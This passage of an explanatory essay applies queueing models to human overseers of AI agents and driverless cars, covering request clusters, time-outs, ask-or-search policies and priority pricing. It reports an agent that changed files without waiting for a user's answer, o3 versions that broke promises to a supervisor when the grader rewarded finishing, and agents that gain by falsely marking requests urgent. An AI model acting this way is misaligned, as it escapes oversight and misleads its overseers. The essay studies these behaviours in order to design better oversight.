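The index of dispersion measures that clustering. A designer calculates it by dividing the log of requests into equal periods, counting the requests in each, and dividing the variance of the counts by their mean. Poisson requests give an index of 1 for periods of any length. With the index for long periods in place of A, Kingman's approximation gives waits of 29, 53 and 41 minutes for the last three rows with three overseers, which are 6% to 16% too low. With four overseers it gives 3.4, 6.2 and 4.8 minutes, which are too low by up to half because the approximation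 is reliable only near full load.

### Looking for clusters in a log

The index can depend on the length of the periods in which the designer counts requests. The hour-long busy spells in the table give an index of 1.3 for five-minute periods, 3.6 for one-hour periods and 7.5 for very long ones. Batches of five give an index of 5 whether the designer counts by the minute or by the day. An index that keeps rising as the periods get longer is a sign of busy spells rather than batches.

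The index also varies by chance. An eight-hour day has 96 five-minute periods, and if requests are Poisson, the index will fall between about 0.7 and 1.3 on 19 days out of 20. One-hour periods require several weeks of logs, because each day has only eight of them. The designer should also compare the same hour on different days, because a predictable afternoon peak raises the index even if requests are otherwise independent.

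A log can't show a common cause that hasn't occurred yet. Waymo's confirmation policy dated from its early deployment and, by the company's account, had worked during smaller outages. Requests can also trigger further requests, which a log from quiet days may not show. For example, a stopped car slows the cars behind it, which may then stop and ask for help too. Mathematicians call this a Hawkes process, in which each arrival temporarily raises the chance of another. If each request directly triggers half a further request on average, the total number doubles and the long-period index is 4.

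### Staffing for batches

In Daw, Hampshire and Pender's main example, a single driverless car sends its support centre a batch of requests at once. The car simulates several ways the situation ahead could develop and sends each one to a different operator. The same mathematics applies to batches from many vehicles.

If batches double in size but come as often as before, the centre needs twice as many operators, and so twice the spare capacity. If batches come twice as often instead, it needs less than twice as many, because separate batches partly even out over time, while requests within a batch arrive together. In Daw's estimates, Los Angeles has just over twice the annual mileage of Minneapolis but needs only 1.8 times as many operators. A designer who treats batches simply as a higher arrival rate will therefore hire too few people.

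When more agents depend on the same outside service, the service fails as often as before, but each failure produces more requests for help. Spare overseer capacity therefore has to grow in proportion to the fleet. Staffing by the square-root rule would provide much less.

The number of overseers needed grows more slowly if requests become more clustered but their total number stays the same. In the running example, requests that arrive in batches of five wait an average of 1.2 minutes with six overseers, about as long as single requests wait with four. Batches of ten need eight or nine overseers to keep the wait about the same.

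### One stuck robot, several requests

In a closely coordinated team, a single failure can produce a batch of requests. Kaminka and Elmaliach point out in *Single Operator, Multiple Robots* that when one robot in a formation gets stuck, the robots that depend on it may soon ask for help too. They then stand idle while the operator deals with the first one.

Kaminka and Elmaliach had idle robots help with a search. They put three robot dogs in a triangular formation, disabled one, and asked 25 novice operators to find it through the other robots' cameras. In one version, the operator steered one robot at a time while the other stood still. In another, any robot the operator wasn't steering walked to where the disabled robot should have been, and searched in a spiral if it wasn't there.

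This shared search was clearly faster than steering alone when the disabled robot was far from its expected place. When the robot was where its teammates expected it, the robots did about as well without the operator. The experiment measured only the search for one robot, not how long requests waited in line. But if waiting robots can shorten the time needed to answer a request, a batch of related requests may take less of the overseer's time than the same number of unrelated ones. AI agents could similarly collect error messages or test possible causes while they wait.

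### When every agent sees the same outdated line

Naor's joining rule assumes that each agent can see all the requests ahead of it. Agents that read a display updated every few minutes may all see the same empty line and join at once. With three overseers and answers worth 40 minutes of work, a self-interested agent should join only if fewer than 30 requests are waiting or being answered. If all 40 agents join because of an outdated display, the last ten lose more by waiting than they gain from the answer.

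The opposite error can follow if the display updates only once an hour and its latest count came just after the rush. It will keep showing 40 requests while the overseers work through them, and every agent that reads it will stay away, even when the pool is nearly idle. Identical agents with identical information make the same choice, but requests from agents that run different models or have different tasks would be more spread out.

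The simplest remedy is for the program that runs the queue to count each request as it arrives and give the agent its actual position before the agent commits to waiting. If that isn't possible, each agent can join with a probability that keeps the expected number of requests reasonable.

### When no agent asks

A common cause can also keep every agent from asking for help. Suppose each of 40 agents has a one in ten chance of overlooking a certain danger. If their errors are independent, at least one agent will almost certainly ask. If they are copies of one model with the same instructions, there may be close to a one in ten chance that none of them asks and the overseers see an empty queue when they are needed.

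Copies of one model do share mistakes, as the unanimous but wrong answers in Saketos and colleagues' medical-exam experiment show. Using different models only partly solves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. These are errors on test questions rather than failures to ask for help, but agents confident of the same wrong answer have little reason to ask.

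Queueing models don't capture this because they only account for requests that arrive. Overseers also need to check some work that no agent has flagged. Random checks work well here because if all 40 agents are making the same mistake, an overseer can find it by looking closely at any one of them.

### One answer for many agents

Correlated requests can also take less work than independent ones, because one answer may settle many of them. If all 40 agents have the same question and the software detects this, one overseer can answer everyone in 4 minutes. Answering them separately would keep three overseers busy for most of an hour. If the 40 requests contain five different questions, each asked by eight agents, merging the duplicates cuts the average wait from 23 minutes to 48 seconds.

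Waymo's main change after the power cut, in effect, lets one decision replace many confirmations. According to its filing, the company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests about dark signals.

Merging also spreads a mistake to every agent that asked. If overseers get 5% of answers wrong, 40 separate answers contain two mistakes on average. With one merged answer, the average number of agents given a wrong answer is still two, but there is a 5% chance that all 40 are wrong together, which is worse if the harm is hard to contain. Merging can save enough time for a second overseer to check the answer. Two overseers who each spend 4 minutes on the merged question use 8 minutes in total, compared with 160 for separate answers.

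Requests that look alike may also need different answers. During the power cut, police directed traffic at some intersections, so treating the dark signal as a four-way stop there would have been wrong. The program that merges requests should therefore show the overseer which agents an answer will reach and let the overseer exclude some.

A merged answer also helps only with the problem it was written for. Marking a blackout, for example, would not have solved either of two other problems Waymo had in San Francisco. Heavy traffic after the July 4 fireworks stranded dozens of its cars, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, Waymo paused its service there again, this time because of flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

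### Preparing for a surge

Waymo now has alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. A designer can use the Poisson formula to set the threshold for such an alert. In the running example, ten or more requests within four minutes would occur by chance only about once in 18 eight-hour days, so that count is a reasonable trigger. But an alert based on requests goes off only when the line is already forming. In San Francisco the first signals were out five hours before the requests surged, so it would have been better to watch the signals as well. The equivalent for AI agents is to monitor the services and tools they share, and the model's own reliability.

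Extra staff help much less if they arrive late. Suppose all 40 agents ask at once, and seven more people then join the three overseers. The average wait falls from 23 minutes to 14 if the extra staff start 15 minutes after the requests, but only to 20 if they start after half an hour. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but, according to KQED, gave no numbers. Myrna Melgar, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, called Waymo's support "adequate for the day-to-day", which is what ordinary staffing formulas are designed to achieve.

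The company also told the hearing that it was creating a kind of triage system for operational problems, according to a summary by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). Triage should consider which agents are holding up others. Under the cμ rule, a car that blocks five others should have the waiting cost of all six, and an agent that has locked a file others need should also move up the line.

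Drills can test how overseers handle a surge of requests, which logs from quiet months don't show. San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans and exercises that scale with the size of a company's fleet. After the July 4 gridlock, the mayor called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A simple drill for a pool of AI agents could make a shared test service fail without warning and time how long someone takes to notice, merge the requests and call in more people.

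California has since adopted rules that address part of the problem. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces that companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and that local emergency officials can issue electronic directives to keep vehicles out of an area. The 30-second limit does not apply to cars waiting for an assistant.

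Even a well-prepared pool of overseers will sometimes keep agents waiting, so it matters where and how they wait. Smith distinguishes a car that pauses in a lane of traffic from one that keeps moving safely or reaches a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. An AI agent can likewise undo or complete a half-finished change and release any files it has locked before it stops. It should do this when it sends the request, because the wait is unpredictable and could last one minute or fifty.

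## When agents stop waiting, or keep working while they wait

An agent that has stopped in a stable state can in principle wait for hours, but many systems put a time limit on requests, and telephone callers hang up when they tire of waiting. The M/M/c model doesn't account for requests that leave the line unanswered. These departures shorten the line, sometimes so much that an overloaded pool of overseers seems to be keeping up.

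### Requests that run out of time

Conny Palm, a Swedish telephone engineer, extended M/M/c by giving each caller a random time limit, exponentially distributed with mean 1/θ. A caller who is still in line when the limit runs out reneges, or leaves without an answer. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2005) call this model Erlang A, for abandonment, in *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers*. An agent can renege because its request times out, or because it has found the answer elsewhere and withdraws the request.

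Suppose requests to the pool of three have an average limit of 10 minutes, so θ is 6 an hour. When j requests are waiting, they lapse at a combined rate of 6j an hour, while the overseers complete 45 an hour. Once all three overseers are busy, the chance of having j requests waiting is 40/(45 + 6j) times the chance of having j − 1. Averaging over all the states gives 0.92 requests waiting. By Little's law the average wait is 0.92/40 of an hour, or 1.4 minutes, and 6 × 0.92 = 5.5 requests lapse an hour.

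| Pool | Average wait | Requests that lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Three overseers, no limit | 9.6 minutes | none |
| Three overseers, random limits averaging 10 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 5.5 an hour (14%) |
| Three overseers, fixed limit of 10 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 2.2 an hour (6%) |
| Four overseers, random limits averaging 10 minutes | 31 seconds | 2.1 an hour (5%) |
| Three overseers, random limits, 60 requests an hour | 3.0 minutes | 18 an hour (30%) |

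With random limits, one request in seven lapses, and the average wait falls by six-sevenths. If the pool instead turned away the same share of requests at random, the average wait would still be 3.4 minutes. Lapses shorten the line more because they happen mostly when it is long. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn give a similar example of a call centre with 50 staff, where 3.1% of callers hang up. The average wait is 3.7 seconds, compared with 20.8 seconds if nobody hung up and 8.8 seconds if 3.1% fewer people had called.

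In the last row of the table, the pool receives 60 requests an hour and can answer 45. Time limits keep the backlog from growing indefinitely and hold the average wait to three minutes. A manager might take that for good service, but nearly a third of requests get no answer. For this reason, Mandelbaum and Zeltyn recommend the share of callers who hang up before being answered as the best single measure of a call centre's performance.

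A fixed limit causes fewer lapses than random limits with the same average, because one in ten of the random limits is shorter than a minute. The exponential distribution is a simplification even for human callers, whose measured patience does not follow it, according to *The MAP/M/s+G Call Center Model with General Patience Times* (2019). According to *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (2017), a tutorial on large service systems, the distribution's exact shape matters little in a big pool that balances staffing against waiting, apart from how many callers give up almost at once. If every agent has the same ten-minute limit, no agent gives up that early.

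### What happens after a time-out

At 5.5 lapses an hour, 44 requests lapse in an eight-hour day. If the default is to proceed, agents take 44 actions that they had asked a person to check, and if one in ten is wrong, they make about four mistakes a day. If the default is to cancel, as in *SARC*'s purchasing system, 44 tasks stop, including many that an overseer would have approved. In both cases the overseers are busy only 77% of the time, down from 89%, so a manager looking at utilisation might conclude that the pool has staff to spare.

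Proceeding is reasonable only when the agent can easily undo the action. The agent with the sales report, for example, can mark its figures as provisional and correct them when the answer comes.

Driverless vehicles usually try to reach a safe state. Motional told Senator Markey in a letter that if remote staff cannot resolve a car's problem, the car stays in a minimum risk condition and the company may send someone to help in person. The request then moves to a second, much slower queue.

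A stopped car can also do harm. After a mass shooting in Austin, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance until a police officer got in and drove it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Designers therefore have to decide which state is safe for each kind of task.

Makers of AI agents have chosen different defaults. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers building agents on Claude, a request for approval or clarification can stay pending indefinitely, and the agent stays paused until the developer's program returns a response. If the answer may take longer than the program can reasonably keep running, the developer can "defer" the decision, which makes the program exit and later resume from a saved session. Waiting for an answer avoids unapproved actions, but the agent may sit idle all night unless the developer also sends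 someone a notification, which the documentation explains how to do.

*Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for agent developers from the data company Snowflake, describes a stricter default, under which a request that needs approval fails if the developer has supplied no function to handle approvals.

Cursor, an AI code editor, treated questions as skipped if they timed out while the user was idle, which its makers did not intend. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Problem with cursor skipping the questions* describes a fix that keeps a question pending even if the connection drops and resumes. In a second thread, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior and leaves the chat in a broken state*, a user who tested a later version wrote that the problem was still not completely solved.

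Another user reported in June 2026 that an agent had begun to change files without waiting for an answer (Dillon_Evertsen, in *Agent bypassed a question screen and began modifying files*). Cursor replied that the next version would fix this. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often such failures occur. But they illustrate that a default can come from a network setting that nobody thought of as a rule about oversight. A designer should test the default by leaving a question unanswered overnight.

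### Asking again

A fourth default is to repeat the question. Erlang A does not model repeats separately, so Mandelbaum and Zeltyn count repeat calls as ordinary arrivals. That works only if the wait does not affect the number of repeats, but it usually does.

If every agent in the running example asks again as soon as its request lapses, with a new random time limit that averages 10 minutes, no agent leaves the line for good. The line is then as long as it would be without limits, with 6.4 requests waiting on average, and the average total wait for an answer returns to 9.6 minutes. Each waiting request lapses at a rate of 6 an hour, so there are 38 lapses and 38 repeat requests an hour. The pool therefore receives 78 requests an hour, of which only 40 are new questions.

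If the agents' questions rise by a tenth, from 40 to 44 an hour, the line grows to 42 requests on average and the pool receives almost 300 requests an hour, most of them repeats. A manager who didn't know about the repeats would look for a sudden surge in demand.

Repeats do more damage if they take up overseers' time. Suppose each agent sends a second copy of its question after waiting 10 minutes and leaves the first in line. In the pool of three, 35% of requests, about 14 an hour, wait longer than that. If an overseer had to answer every copy in full, the load would rise to 54 requests an hour. The pool can answer only 45, so the backlog would grow, more requests would wait over 10 minutes, and agents would send more copies. To prevent this, the software should treat a repeat as an update to the original request, which keeps its place in line.

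### Choosing how long an agent waits

A designer can set how long an agent waits for an answer before giving up, whereas a call centre has to estimate its callers' patience. In Naor's model, robots can see the line and shouldn't have a time limit. Overseers answer in order of arrival, so a robot's expected remaining wait only gets shorter, and if it was right to join, it has no reason to leave later. A limit makes more sense if the agent can't see the line, because a long wait then suggests that the line is longer than usual or that nobody is on duty. It also makes sense if the answer loses its value after a certain time.

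An agent also loses less time waiting if it has other work to do. In the pool of three without time limits, an agent gets its answer an average of 13.6 minutes after asking, including the 4 minutes that the overseer spends on it. An agent with no other work is idle for all of that time. With 10 minutes of other work, it is idle for an average of 6.2 minutes, and with 20 minutes, for an average of 2.7. Even with 20 minutes of other work, it is sometimes idle because some answers take longer than that.

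So an agent with plenty of other work can set a long limit on its waiting time, and should ask early. An agent with nothing else to do might use the time to look for the answer itself.

### How many failed searches are enough

Wang and colleagues work out when a single agent should search and when it should ask. Their agent lacks one fact, which is in its records with probability p. If the fact is there, each search finds it with probability α. Every failure makes it less likely that the fact is there at all, so after k failed searches the chance that the next one succeeds is

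q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 4% for the fifth.

In each period, the person is available with probability a. A search costs c, a period of delay w, a notification κ and an answer η. For an agent that has finished all its other work, the best policy consists of two thresholds. The first is the number of failed searches after which it should ask. The second is the number after which it should stop searching even while it waits for the answer. While the person is unavailable, a waiting agent should search again only if

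q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

The bracket is what a successful search saves: the cost of the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods.

In their example, w and η are 1, the person is available half the time and a search costs 0.1. A successful search then saves 3. The fifth search has a 4.3% chance of success, so it is worth 0.13 and the agent should try it. The sixth is worth only 0.07, which is less than it costs, so the agent should not try it.

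This second threshold is five failures regardless of the notification cost, because the agent has already incurred it. The first threshold rises with that cost. If the cost is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. It should search once before asking if the cost is 3, three times if it is 8, and six times if it is 60, which is one more search than it would make if it had already asked.

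### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work should sometimes ask its question sooner rather than put it off. In their example, the records hold the fact half of the time, and one search shows whether they do. The person is again available in half of all periods. A search carries a penalty of 0.1, and a period of delay, a notification and an answer each carry a penalty of 1.

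First take an agent with no other work. If it searches first, it pays 1.1 for the search and the period that the search takes. Half of the time the search fails, and the agent then pays 1 for the notification, 2 on average for the delay and 1 for the answer. The expected total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.10. If the agent asks first and searches only when the person is unavailable, the expected total is 3.30. The same model gives these costs for an agent that also has one period of other work:

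| Situation | Search first | Ask first | Chance that the person must answer under the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 | 50% |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 | 75% |
| One period of other work, no searching after asking | 3.60 | 4.00 | 50% |

An agent with other work to do can keep working while it waits for an answer and lose no time, whereas a search delays that work by one period. In the second row, asking first therefore delays the work less, and the person answers more often.

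The last row describes products in which an agent that has asked a question can't search while it waits for the person. Asking ends its chance of finding the answer alone, so it should search first. If the designer lets agents search after asking and withdraw questions they no longer need, the agent should ask at once. It withdraws some questions, but it also asks some that it would otherwise never have asked. Overall, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, while the total cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55. Compared with searching first, asking at once lowers the cost of delay by 0.75 and of searches by 0.05, but raises the cost of notifications by 0.50 and of answers by 0.25.

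The saving is only 0.05, or 1.4%, and the person has to give a quarter of an answer more on average. If each answer delays other agents by more than a fifth of a period in total, searching first is again better for the group. With three overseers and 40 requests an hour, one more request adds about 95 minutes to the others' combined waiting time, so searching first is probably better in a busy pool. Wang and colleagues note that these results describe one agent in isolation. Their method for coordinating several agents makes the agents search more and ask less.

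The reversal also occurs only for some values of p, the chance that the records hold the fact. In the example, other work changes the agent's first move only if p is between 42% and 52.5%, and withdrawal does so only if p is between 36.7% and 52.5%. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined, so that effect seems fairly general. Withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting but raised the number of answers in only 19% to 40% of them. Designers therefore shouldn't assume, without a trial, that a withdrawal option will increase or reduce interruptions.

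In the model, the person is equally likely to be available in every period. A real manager may instead check in twice a day and answer everything at once. An agent should then have its question ready before the session starts. If an agent is still searching when the manager leaves, it may have to wait until the next session.

### Questions that Waymo's cars resolve themselves

Waymo's robotaxis seem to ask questions early, with the option of withdrawing them, on a large scale. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that a car may ask remote staff for context even if it can confidently proceed without their answer. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and usually resolves its question before the staff answer.

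Wang and colleagues' reasoning implies that a car that can keep driving should ask for help early, and that a car that asks often may be using its waiting time well. But Waymo doesn't give the exact share of requests that its cars resolve on their own. A pool of 70 assistants also normally has little or no line, so assistants have probably already opened many of those requests by the time the car no longer needs an answer.

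The share of requests that cars resolve themselves can also change suddenly. Suppose it is normally 90% but falls to 50% when traffic lights fail across a city. The number of requests that need an answer then rises fivefold, even if the cars send no more requests than before. Erlang A would not predict this increase if the designer had estimated θ from ordinary days, because agents withdraw fewer questions when they find fewer answers themselves.

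### Answers that arrive after the situation has changed

An overseer may approve a purchase at a price that has gone up since the agent asked, or tell a car to pass an obstacle that has since moved. Suppose that, in the running example, something relevant to each request changes at random, once an hour on average. With three overseers and no time limits, 19% of answers would be out of date on arrival, compared with 8% with four overseers.

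Much of this is avoidable if the software updates the request when an overseer opens it. An answer can then become outdated only if the situation changes while the overseer is answering, which happens to 6% of answers however long the line is.

Agents can also check an answer before they act on it. Zoox's letter says that even if an assistant's view of the scene is out of date, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk. Waymo makes a similar promise in its letter, which links to a video of a car that delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

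Such checks have failed at least once. A federal investigation cited by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. Markey's office asks whether the car had sent the operator outdated information, but gives no answer. Whatever caused the error, the car did not reject the advice. A car's sensors can detect a cyclist in its path, but a car that has asked a person what a scene means may have no good way to tell that the answer is wrong.

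For an AI agent, the simplest check is to store the facts the request depended on, such as the price or the version of a file, and compare them with the current ones before acting. If they differ, the approval no longer applies and the agent has to ask again. Repeated requests add to the overseers' load, so overseers should give answers that stay valid for longer where they can. An approval for "this supplier, up to €55,000, until Friday" would still apply after a small price change.

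If an agent has carried on with a provisional assumption, a late answer also has to reach the work in progress. Replit's documentation for its coding agent describes two ways to handle a message that arrives while the agent is working. "Steer" applies the message to the current turn, and "queue" saves it until the turn ends. An answer that contradicts the agent's assumption should be sent with "steer", because otherwise the agent may spend another half hour on a report that uses the wrong time zone.

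### What to log

Each question should keep the same identifier every time the agent repeats it. The log should record when the agent asked, when an overseer opened the request, and when and how the request ended. Without the identifier, a designer who saw 78 requests an hour in the repeat example would conclude that the pool needed at least six overseers to keep up, when three can handle the 40 distinct questions.

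When a request lapses, the log should record what the agent did next and how it turned out, because there is no other way to tell whether the default is safe. The average wait should also include lapsed requests. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn point out that if managers count only the waits of callers who get an answer, they score best by serving callers last come, first served, which leaves the longest-waiting callers to give up.

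Withdrawn requests need a separate count, with a note of whether an overseer had opened them and for how long. Some companies' records may not include this information. Aurora says it starts recording a remote assistance session when a specialist opens the software, so the recordings alone would not include a request that the truck withdrew before then.

A designer can also use the log to estimate how long agents take to find answers themselves. Averaging the times of withdrawn requests would give too low a figure, because it leaves out the agents that an overseer answered first. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) addresses the same problem with emergency callers, whose patience can be measured only if they hang up. It relates the share of callers who abandon to the average wait of all callers. In the Erlang A example, 13.7% of requests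 lapse and the average wait is 1.37 minutes. Dividing 0.137 by 1.37 gives a rate of 0.1 a minute, which corresponds to the correct average limit of 10 minutes. Averaging only the waits of lapsed requests would give 2.1 minutes.

To track outdated answers, the log should record how old the information the overseer saw was, and whether the agent rejected the answer, asked again or had to redo work. Agents will miss some outdated answers, so someone should also compare a random sample of approvals with the facts at the time the agent acted.

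## When agents gain by asking too much, too little or too urgently

The queueing models so far take as given how much each agent gains from an answer and loses by waiting. For a language-model agent, both depend on how its developer trained it, its instructions and how soon its owner wants the work. These gains and losses need not match what an answer is worth, so the agent may ask too often, ask too rarely or mislabel how urgent its request is.

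### What training rewards

Suppose an agent would guess wrong with probability p. In training it scores 1 for a correctly finished task and 0 for anything else, and nobody answers its questions. Stopping to ask scores 0 and guessing scores 1 − p on average, so guessing is better even if it fails nine times in ten. If training instead only deducts a point for each error, with no penalty for asking, guessing scores −p on average and asking scores 0, so the agent should ask whenever it has any doubt.

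The owner wants the agent to ask if p, the probability that its guess is wrong, times the loss from a wrong guess exceeds the total loss from asking, including delays to other agents. Suppose a wrong guess wastes two hours of an agent's work. In the pool of three overseers, one more request takes about 109 minutes of agents' time (14 for the agent that asks and 95 for the others), so asking is worthwhile only if p is above 90%. With four overseers, a request takes a little over 10 minutes, and asking is worthwhile if p is above about 9%. A developer who trains one model for thousands of customers can't know which pool it will be used in.

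An agent can also lose points for stopping when it should. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a web browser for simulated users, some of whom asked to see a draft or review the work before the agent submitted anything. In 343 runs on tasks such as sending an offer, the agent scored lower than it had with the task's original wording, but in 138 of those runs it had stopped as the user wanted. A developer who used that score as a training reward would teach agents to skip the review.

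Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied how far training makes a model follow whatever its grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the other, the reverse was true. They then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing and 9% when it supposedly rewarded honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

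This is good evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend more on what the grader rewards. It doesn't show that such models ask for help too rarely, because none of the tests measured requests for help. The o3 versions also had no safety training, and the trend was weaker on some tasks than on others. The same tendency could also make a model ask too often, if it expects its grader to reward questions.

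### How often agents ask, and about what

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 programming and database tasks, most with three to five gaps, meaning facts that were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only if the question concerned a real gap. The table gives the results for the database tasks, which an agent passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

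| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 36% of the gaps.

If the 40 requests an hour in the running example came from agents that asked like Claude Opus 4.6, about 22 would be useful. If those agents asked every useful question and no useless ones, they would send about 35 an hour, and the average wait with three overseers would fall from 9.6 minutes to about 4. If the 40 requests came from agents like GPT-5.3-Codex, about 22 would again be useful, but they would cover only 14% of the gaps. Covering all of them would take 158 requests an hour and at least 11 overseers.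 The benchmark's tasks have far more gaps than most real work, so the true difference would be smaller, but a short queue can still mean that agents are guessing instead of asking.

Agents also find most gaps only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description to read. So a designer can't expect agents to ask all their questions at the start of a shift.

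Replacing one model with another can suddenly change the arrival rate of requests for help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

More recent models still ask few questions, and often about the wrong thing. Li and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and counted 609 questions in 3,330 runs. Only 24% of the questions concerned something the user had left out. Making GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting did not improve its average score on the simulated users' requests, which went from 0.434 to 0.421. Most of the lost points came from requirements that the user had stated and the agent had attempted but got wrong. Requiring every agent to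 ask first would add requests to the overseers' queue without fixing those mistakes.

Evidence from real use is more encouraging but less precise. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may still stop at the wrong moments. Of the times it stopped by itself, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 12% were to get a password or other access. An owner can prevent many access requests by granting access in advance.

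### Training agents to ask better questions

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task it earned up to one more point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had found. The trained model asked about more gaps, wasted fewer questions and passed more of the tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

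However, the reward favours asking. With an average of 3.8 gaps per task, each gap found adds about 0.26 at the end, so a useful question earns about 0.56 in total. An agent therefore gains on average by asking any question with more than a 15% chance of being useful. An overseer with nothing else to do could tolerate that, but a pool at 89% utilisation could not. The deduction would have to be about 0.56 instead of 0.1 to make agents ask only when a question is more likely than not to be useful.

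### When every request is urgent

An agent may also know more than the pool does about how urgent its request is. When a quarter of the running example's requests are urgent and all labels are honest, urgent requests wait 1.4 minutes on average and ordinary ones 12.3. An agent with an ordinary request can therefore save 10.9 minutes by marking it urgent. If the label is free, every agent gains by using it, and the gain grows as more agents do so:

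| Requests marked urgent | Average wait if marked urgent | Average wait if not | Time saved by a false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4 minutes | 12.3 minutes | 10.9 minutes |
| 50% | 1.9 minutes | 17 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 75% | 3.2 minutes | 29 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Almost all | 9.6 minutes | 86 minutes | 77 minutes |

In the last row, the order of service no longer depends on urgency. Genuinely urgent requests wait seven times as long as they would with honest labels, and an agent that still labels its requests honestly waits almost an hour and a half. If a minute's delay does five times as much harm for an urgent request as for an ordinary one, the total harm from waiting is 75% higher than with honest labels.

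Agents can learn to label requests urgent without intending to deceive anyone. If training or later tuning rewards fast completion, it will reinforce the urgent label because urgent requests get faster answers.

### Charging for priority

Mendelson and Whang (1990), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, extended Naor's toll to several priority levels and found prices that remove the gain from false labels. Each level's price equals the cost of the delay that a request at that level imposes on others. At these prices, users who decide in their own interest whether to join, and at what priority, also maximise the system's total net value.

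Mendelson and Whang's model has one server, but the same reasoning works for the pool of three. Suppose each minute of delay loses 1 unit of value for an ordinary request and 5 for an urgent one. Labeling one more request urgent saves it 10.9 minutes and delays the others by the same total. About 0.4 minutes of that delay falls on urgent requests, so the others lose 12.5 units. If the urgent label carries a surcharge of 12.5 units, an agent with an ordinary request would pay 12.5 to save 10.9, so it has no reason to lie. An agent with an urgent request would save 55, so it still gains by paying the surcharge.

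A surcharge of exactly 12.5 stops deterring false urgent labels if more than about 36% of requests are already marked urgent, because a false label then saves more than 12.5 minutes. A surcharge of 30 would deter them until 80% of requests were marked urgent, and agents with urgent requests would still pay it. If almost every request already has the label, the surcharge has to start above 77 and come down as false labels disappear. It also has to change with the load, because at 44 requests an hour a false label would save 74 minutes even if all the others were honest.

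Later work relaxes some of the model's assumptions. *Optimal incentive-compatible pricing for M/G/1 queues* (2003) extends the results to other distributions of service times. *Optimal Price and Delay Differentiation in Large-Scale Queueing Systems* covers several servers, but for a firm maximising its own revenue.

That goal can lead to quite different prices. In *An optimal mechanism charging for priority in a queue*, Haviv and Winter (2020) considered customers who all have the same waiting costs. They found that a seller can earn the most by offering each customer priority at a randomly drawn fee, and that every customer then buys it. Sorting these customers has no benefit, since none is in more of a hurry than the others. A company that rents out overseers could likewise make money from urgent labels that do nothing for its customers as a group.

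### Bidding for one operator

Robots can also bid for help. *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) describes a bidding system for robots that share one operator whose skill they don't know. At each step, a robot's bid is the reward it expects with help minus the reward it expects without help, plus a bonus if the help would reveal more about the operator's skill. The operator helps the robot with the highest positive bid, and all the robots then learn how well the operator did.

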